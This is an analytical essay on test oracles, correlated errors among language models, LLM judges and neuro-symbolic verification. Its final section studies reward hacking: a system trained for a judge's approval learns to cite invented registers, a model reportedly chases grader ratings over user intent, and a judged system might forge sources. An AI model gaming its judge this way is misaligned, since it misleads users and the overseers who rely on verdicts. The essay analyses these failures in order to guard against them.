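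John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence in a well-known experiment published in 1986. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. Each version had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran all the versions on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of another, heavily tested program. No version failed on more than 1 percent of the inputs, but versions written separately failed on the same difficult cases. Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times as many as independence would predict, and eight versions failed together on two inputs.

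Comparing two systems can reveal an error even when both fail on the same input, as long as their wrong outputs differ. The most important factor is how often they give the same wrong answer.

Language models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions and found that the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. Without an answer key, nobody would know which model was best or when to overrule the majority.

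*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models agree when both are wrong. Such agreement was substantially more common between models that shared a developer or base architecture, and between more accurate models. Two highly accurate models used as a pseudo-oracle may therefore be less independent than a tester expects.

Part of this agreement comes from the questions, since even models with nothing else in common may choose the same wrong option if it is especially plausible. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by asking each model every question five times, counting how often two models give the same wrong answer, and comparing that with how often the remaining models coincide on that question. The correction helps explain why models fail together, but it doesn't help a tester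 who relies on their agreement, because a shared mistake passes the tester's comparison whatever its cause.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) examined 568 forecasts each from GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters and concludes that asking all three models is only slightly more informative than asking one. The 0.77 figure probably overstates how many false beliefs the models share, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. The models tested are also old now.

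Comparing systems is still useful for finding errors. Like a metamorphic relation, though, agreement can't show that an answer is true.

### Agreement among accepted programs

Programming competitions suit pseudo-oracles because many people solve the same problem separately and a platform accepts or rejects each solution. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, used accepted solutions to judge tests that language models had written. Each test had an input and an expected output. For one group of 114 problems, they had a panel of three accepted programs per problem.

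They kept only the inputs on which every accepted program gave the same output, then checked whether each language model had predicted that output. A model with 7 billion parameters predicted it 28 percent of the time, and one with 9 billion predicted it 50 percent of the time. Both models are small, so larger ones would probably do better. But the experiment shows that a model can be a poor oracle even when it is given the full problem and worked examples.

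Liang and colleagues describe these percentages as agreement with the panel, not as correctness. A platform accepts a program after a finite number of tests, so the accepted programs may share an undiscovered fault. An input may also break the rules of the problem, in which case the output is neither right nor wrong. For example, if the problem guarantees a list of at least one number, an accepted program may do anything with an empty list.

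To find out what disagreement between programs means, two doctoral students reviewed 300 inputs. Each input had run on one accepted program, but at least one other had failed on it or given a different output. The students didn't know what any program had done. From their judgments, Liang and colleagues estimated that both reviewers would call 94.4 percent of such inputs invalid and 3.6 percent valid. Both students judged 18 of the 300 inputs valid. The outputs they worked out by hand for these 18 supported the first program in 13 cases and another program in one, and were inconclusive in the other four.

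So discarding every disputed test loses some good ones. The students didn't review any inputs on which the whole panel agreed, so the study doesn't measure how often the panel was unanimously wrong.

### Language models as judges

Judging an answer takes knowledge of the subject unless the grader has a key, in which case it mostly takes careful reading. The grader for AA-Omniscience, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is given the reference answer. Jackson and colleagues chose this model because its grades matched people's better than those of the other models they tried.

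A model that judges answers without a reference can rely only on what it learned in training. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from Artificial Analysis, gives a rough idea of how much such a model doesn't know. The most accurate model listed, Claude Fable 5.1, answered 68 percent of the questions correctly. On nearly a third of them, it would have to judge other systems' answers without being able to give the right one itself. Its accuracy as a judge could be higher, because recognising a right answer may be easier than recalling it. But measuring that accuracy requires an answer key, and there is none for the claims that people find hard to check.

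The number of labels counted as wrong can depend heavily on the choice of judges and how their verdicts are combined. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) had a model look for errors in a collection of human preferences between chatbot replies, and the model found 191. When models from two other companies reviewed the same pairs, at least two of the three judges confirmed 118 errors, and all three confirmed only 38. The judges differed mainly in how strict they were before calling a label wrong. These labels record which reply is better, which is less clear-cut than a fact such as who was mayor.

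*Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software* (Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues, 2025) describes model-based oracles as unstable and recommends combining the verdicts from several runs, using a rule that depends on the requirement. An output that must follow a strict format should pass only if no run violates it, whereas a majority is enough for politeness. Truth at every point of a region requires the strict rule, but repeated runs still don't correct an error that the judge makes every time.

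A judge's average accuracy can matter less than whether it shares the system's false beliefs. Suppose a system gives 10,000 answers, 100 of them false, and a judge correctly classifies 95 percent of the true answers and 95 percent of the false ones. It accepts 9,405 true answers and 5 false ones, so the error rate among accepted answers is about 0.05 percent. If the judge instead shares 60 of the system's 100 false beliefs, it accepts those 60 false answers and about 2 of the other 40. It still accepts 95 percent of the true answers, but the error rate rises to about 0.65 percent.

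### What stands behind a verdict

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviews 83 studies in which language models write or act as test oracles for software. Mughal and Bilal argue that the reason to trust a verdict has to come from its "source of authority", which is whatever one would cite to defend it, and that "a model judged it" only describes how someone reached the verdict.

They distinguish seven such sources, and their example is a program that decides whether 1900 was a leap year. The authority for the answer "no" might be

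- a written specification, such as the rule about years that divide by 100
- the program's existing code or tests
- a separately written program
- an earlier version of the same program
- criteria that a person supplies for this occasion
- basic signs of health, such as not crashing
- the judge's own knowledge from training.

The last source in their scheme has no counterpart in the survey by Barr and colleagues. Just over half of the studies reached verdicts without any specification. This lets a model judge undocumented programs, but if someone challenges the verdict, there is little to check it against. The studies mostly evaluated their oracles by how closely they resembled a known oracle, and less often by whether they caught deliberately inserted faults.

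The same distinction applies to factual answers, though Mughal and Bilal excluded studies that test language models themselves. A model used as a judge may give the same verdict on "Jones was mayor" whether it relies on the town's register in its prompt or only on its training. If the register was in the prompt, a doubtful reader can check it. Otherwise the reader has no source to check, and asking the judge for its reasons only produces more text from the same model.

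They rank sources by how well each can be defended, not by measured error rates. They accept that a faulty specification may be worse than a well-tested program. Similarly, a misprinted register could be worse than a good memory.

### A learned judge inside a specification

A neural network that acts as a judge can be part of the property to be proved. Xuan Xie, Kristian Kersting and Daniel Neider proposed this in 2022 under the name neuro-symbolic verification. They wanted to verify requirements such as "the car brakes whenever there is a stop sign ahead", but nobody can define a stop sign in terms of pixels. Their specifications therefore combine logical formulas with trained networks. In this example, one network recognises the stop sign, and the verifier checks whether the driving network responds by braking. Cheng and colleagues had earlier used a learned classifier for bends in the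 road in much the same way.

For questions and answers, let J be a network that returns 1 if it judges y to be a true answer to x. The property is

for all x in R, J(x, f(x)) = 1.

The verifier can treat f and J as one larger network and search all of R for an input that J rejects. This avoids having to write T in comparisons and arithmetic, which nobody can do. It also covers the whole region, unlike an answer key.

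But the proof concerns J's verdicts. To conclude that every output is true, someone would also have to show that J never accepts a false output of f in R, and that condition again can't be stated without T. Testing J on 10,000 labelled answers can't show that the condition holds across the whole region.

Missed objects and false detections affect a proof differently. In the stop sign example, if the first network misses signs covered in snow, the specification doesn't require the car to stop at them, and a proof can succeed even though the car drives straight past. If the network instead mistakes red balloons for stop signs, the specification requires unnecessary braking. The verifier may then report a false counterexample, but a successful proof still covers every real sign.

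J also depends on its training labels. Human labels have the errors described above, and even for images, people disagreed with many labels that a proof had guaranteed. Labels that a model infers without supervision may follow some other prominent feature instead of truth. Also, a judge with wide factual knowledge would be a large language model, which is too large for current verifiers.

### Searching for the judge's mistakes

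The main objection to a learned judge is that training a system for the judge's approval leads it towards answers the judge wrongly approves. The judge's measured accuracy depends on which answers it grades, and this training changes those answers, so accuracy measured before training may not hold afterwards.

Suppose a judge accepts 5 percent of false answers in plain wording, but 30 percent of those that cite an invented register. A system gives 1,000 false answers, 100 of which cite such a register. The judge accepts 45 of the plain answers and 30 of the others, 75 in total. If training rewards the judge's approval and the system learns to cite an invented register every time, the judge accepts 300 of 1,000 false answers. The judge's error rate for each kind of answer hasn't changed, but it accepts four times as many false answers.

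In their study of programming problems, Liang and colleagues searched for test inputs that would expose faulty programs, and treated the outputs of a single accepted program as correct. Adding mutated inputs to the search seemed to raise the share of faulty programs exposed by 10.6 to 13.4 percentage points, depending on the model and the set of problems. They then froze the selected tests and reran them on the other accepted programs. After they removed the tests on which the accepted programs disagreed, the change was between −1.5 and +2.2 points. Nearly all of the apparent improvement had come from inputs on which the single reference program was unreliable.

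For current language models, the evidence is more anecdotal. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not match what the user wanted.

One safeguard is to keep a second judge out of the optimisation and use it only for auditing. This worked well in the programming study, where a single additional program reduced the apparent gains to about 4 points. But different people wrote those programs, and two language models make more of the same mistakes, especially if they come from the same developer. The auditor may therefore wrongly accept the same answers as the judge used in training.

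Another reply is that verification doesn't have to involve training. If a developer trains f without J and only afterwards uses a verifier to check f against J, f can't have been fitted to J's judgments. This removes the pressure towards answers that J wrongly accepts, but not the mistakes that f and J already share. It also works only once, because if the developer retrains f on the counterexamples and repeats the check until the proof succeeds, J becomes a training signal.

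Developers can also retrain the judge. Each counterexample is an input where J rejects f's answer, so a person can decide which of them is wrong and correct J if necessary. This focuses limited human review on disputed cases. However, the search never finds false answers that J accepts, and these make the proof misleading.

The most promising reply is to make the judge's task easier by giving it the relevant source. A judge with the right page of the register only has to compare two names, instead of recalling who was mayor of every town. Its remaining mistakes are misreadings, which people can look for by checking a sample of verdicts against the same pages. The system being judged must be unable to supply or alter those pages, because otherwise optimisation could lead it to forge them.
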